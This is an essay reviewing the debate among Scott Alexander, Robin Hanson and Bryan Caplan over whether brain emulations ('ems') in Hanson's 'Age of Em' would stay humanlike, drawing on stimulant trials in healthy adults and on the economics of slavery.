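Alexander begins with sexual desire because Hanson's book allows for a tweak that suppresses it. Sex takes time and attention, and ems don't need it to reproduce, so Hanson thinks many of the most productive ems might accept the tweak. Alexander, a psychiatrist, says he could already suppress someone's sexual desire with enough Paxil, an antidepressant. He expects the tweak almost as soon as the em era begins.

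Alexander's next example is stimulants such as Adderall and modafinil, which help people concentrate. Their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health, which would hardly matter for an em with no body and a saved backup. Targeting specific parts of the brain would also avoid many of the mental side effects. Alexander sees no reason why employers wouldn't then keep every worker dosed all the time. He worries that ems would become neurologically incapable of letting their minds drift at work. A song by Zack Davis describes an em who drafts contracts and starts wondering about philosophy. Alexander thinks the employer could simply raise this em's dose instead of deleting him.

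Alexander also discusses "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre. In people this takes expensive surgery, but in an em it would take a line of code. If ems controlled their own reward centres, questions about leisure would stop mattering. Alexander is more worried that employers would have that control. Hanson expects little slavery among ems because the rule of law would be strong, slaves work less well than free people, and there is little to gain from enslaving someone who will work for subsistence pay anyway. Alexander answers that even a slave is less helpless than someone whose boss controls what feels good. If such an em were also given the stimulants, it might never have, or want to have, a thought about anything except its task.

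Public disgust might not prevent this, because employers could copy only the 1% of people who agree. If willingness were unrelated to ability, about ten of the thousand most productive people would agree, and their copies could fill any number of jobs.

Alexander compares the result to an "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Eventually its only investors are banks that lend in order to grow, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other such companies. If every company did the same, the economy could keep growing with nobody left to enjoy it.

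He places ems on a spectrum between our world and that one, and sees "almost no interesting difference" between fully tweaked ems and the far end. Things "vaguely human in outline" would still do the work, but he expects their thought processes and results to be the same as at the far end. He isn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious.

That last step seems hasty. An em working on a hard legal problem with total concentration still understands the problem, and might enjoy it. But even if that step is wrong, Hanson's forecast has a problem, because an em that thinks only about contracts has no friendships or religion for a social scientist to predict.

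### Hanson's defence of daydreaming

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson treats the disagreement as largely about values. He says Alexander prizes leisure so highly that he can't see people absorbed in their work as human. Yet Alexander has a demanding full-time job and also writes long, careful essays. Hanson doubts that drugs to suppress sex and daydreaming would make Alexander much more productive, and says many copies of him would be in demand in an em economy "pretty much just as he is".

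He also argues on factual grounds that habits that take people away from their work can make them more productive. Breaks raise output even among motivated workers. According to figures in his book, tiredness lowers mental performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores it by 1% a minute, so six minutes of rest make up for the roughly 6% lost in an hour's work. People whose minds wander can notice problems and opportunities they would miss if they stayed focused. People who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and manage office politics, and love and sex help people form relationships. All these habits survived because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects firms to "repair, reform, and repurpose" them before discarding any.

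Some of these habits would be worth more to an employer than others. An em who spots a hidden flaw in a contract saves the firm money, but one who is good at office politics may only win a promotion that would otherwise go to a colleague, so the employer might happily remove that skill from both. An employer can also avoid breaks by ending a tired copy and starting a rested one, which removes the reason to tweak away the tiredness.

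Hanson admits that the most competitive minds won't be exactly like ours and that it is reasonable to worry about what we would lose. He offers no "long term assurances" and claims only that thoughtless workers wouldn't be the most productive in the early em era.

Hanson doesn't answer the point about reward control. His argument that human faculties are useful does little to answer it, because an employer could leave those faculties in place and change only what the em wants to use them for. An em made to love contract law could still take breaks, daydream about contracts and charm clients. Reward control also weakens his argument that slaves make poor workers, which depends on their lack of motivation.

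Hanson could reply that good work is hard to measure. A boss who can't tell good legal reasoning from bad doesn't know when to press the button. An em who craves the button will learn to please the boss, which may not mean doing the job well. Firms already have this problem with bonuses. Reward control would therefore be most dangerous in jobs where results are easy to check.

Hanson later conceded more about wandering minds in *How Human Are Meditators?* He names the default mode network, a set of brain regions that are active when people rest or daydream, as a plausible candidate for cutting. He thinks our ancestors used spare moments to worry about how others saw them, and that ems might work well with less of this. In 2016, a commenter on Caplan's first post about the book had suggested removing self-awareness from ems, and Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part one could cut out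 and "leave the rest working fine". The later post quotes a description of the default network as the neurological basis for the self. That description also lists moral reasoning, understanding other people and imagining the future among the network's functions, so cutting it might make an em both less human and worse at many jobs.

Hanson points out that meditators try hard to quiet this same network, and that many people see meditation as a high calling. He asks how ems with a quieted network could be both spiritually advanced and empty shells. But a meditator can stop and go back to thinking about her family, whereas an em whose employer has cut the network cannot.

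The post also quotes the writer Sam Harris, who reports that people in one study said they were lost in thought 46.9% of the time. If they got no work done during that time, ending the daydreaming would raise output by 88%, well above the modest gains Hanson assumes. The gain would be much smaller if daydreaming is often useful, or if the best workers already do little of it on the job.

### What stimulants do to healthy people

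Researchers have tested at least a crude form of Alexander's stimulant example on people. Neither he nor Hanson cites this research, most of which came after their exchange. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combines 47 studies that compared a single dose of a drug with a placebo in healthy, rested adults. It reports effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.21 would lift an average person to about the 58th percentile.

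| Drug | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 |

Methylphenidate improved recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42) most, and had almost no effect on switching between tasks. Modafinil clearly improved only the updating of working memory (0.28). The true averages may be smaller, because 22 papers lacked usable data and many of those reported no effect. Ilieva, Hook and Farah had earlier combined 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine, with 1,409 participants, in *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*. According to Roberts and colleagues, that analysis found an effect of 0.45 on delayed memory, 0.20 on self-control and short-term memory,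 and no significant effect on working memory.

Most jobs are more complicated than these tests. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 people the knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Each problem had 10 or 12 items and had to be solved within four minutes. Participants came in four times, at least a week apart, and each time took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, without knowing which.

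The drugs did not significantly change how often people found the best answer, which was about half the time, but they slightly lowered the average value of what people packed. People also tried harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with a placebo. But their choices became more random, and each move added less value. The drop was about as large as that from making a problem 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4.

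People who gained the most value per move on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker performers tended to rise above it. The correlation between performance on the placebo and on methylphenidate was −0.43. This matters for ems because employers would mostly copy exceptional workers, and tweaks may reduce their productivity the most. However, the study tested 40 volunteers recruited on a campus, and nobody has run the experiment on the world's thousand most productive people.

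Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, tested something closer to ordinary study. They gave 75 students either a placebo, methylphenidate before studying some texts, or methylphenidate before an exam on those texts the next day. The average grades were 6.4, 6.6 and 7.0 out of 10, differences that could easily be due to chance. But with about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit.

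All these drugs act on the whole brain, so they are an imperfect guide to the targeted tweaks Alexander has in mind. Engineers could also adjust a tweak for each person and switch it off for difficult problems. But the right region might be hard to find. According to *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, which uses data from 5,795 children, 337 of them taking stimulants, the drugs don't act on the attention networks an engineer might be expected to target. If adults are similar, an employer who wanted more focus might end up adjusting the em's reward system, the tweak that worries Alexander most.

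The trials suggest that crude stimulants bring only modest gains, as Hanson assumes, and that making someone more driven can make their work worse. Employers who measured results might not give stimulants to their best ems for hard problems. In routine work, where persistence matters more, even a small gain could be enough for the tweak to spread.

### Copying the most docile people

Bryan Caplan expects ems to be inhuman even without tweaks. He asks why employers wouldn't just copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He thinks that if they did, it would be silly to talk about ems' love lives or religion.

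Caplan (2016) later argued that most people won't see ems as human, so the law won't either. The humans who make the first ems will decide whom to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in, so he expects slavery to be an option. In his view, the only selfish reason to avoid it is that owners don't know how much a worker can do. In his reply to Hanson, he describes an owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output, and so has to kill 90% of them. With ems, the owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then threaten all later copies with pain unless they match those results. Caplan adds that docile slaves are more profitable because owners needn't spend anything on frightening them. He considers this a great outcome because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

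In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical work. They do not motivate the few hundred most productive people in the world, who are his model for ems. He accepts that ems may be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than we are. But men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we can still understand them by analogy with ourselves.

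Caplan objects that studies of motivation cover workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. This single case is weak evidence because spies had given them an American design.

Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, then reviewed the economic literature. Owners used pain and close control mainly for work such as rowing galleys, mining and picking cotton. Slaves in complex jobs more often had some discretion and could keep part of what they earned. He found no data on what buyers paid for docility, and noted that psychologists link it most strongly to neuroticism, which goes with lower productivity. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, complained that the review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. Its claim that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the US South is doubtful,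 since the 1860 census put them at about a third of the population of the slave states. This error doesn't affect the argument about docility.

Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector. Those copies would be hard to supervise. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey pointed out that a human owner who checked on ordinary ems once a day would leave them alone for what they experienced as years. The owner would need em managers, and McCluskey expects them to feel empathy for their workers for the same reasons human managers do.

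To test how much of the book depends on this dispute, Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan had guessed that at least 90% of the details were wrong, and after the check he said 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 usable judgements, or 63%, and attributed six of the disagreements to Caplan's view of ems as robot-like. Hanson says Caplan expects ems never to disagree with each other and to be upset only by disappointing their masters.

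Caplan describes ems with "little human personality", but nobody like that exists to be scanned. He compares ems to farm animals bred for docility, though breeding produces new variation in each generation and copying just repeats one person. Even the most docile contract lawyer alive has opinions, bad moods and people she would miss. Selection could produce a very submissive workforce whose minds were still human. Removing most of their personality would probably require Alexander's tweaks as well, and docile people might be the least likely to refuse them.
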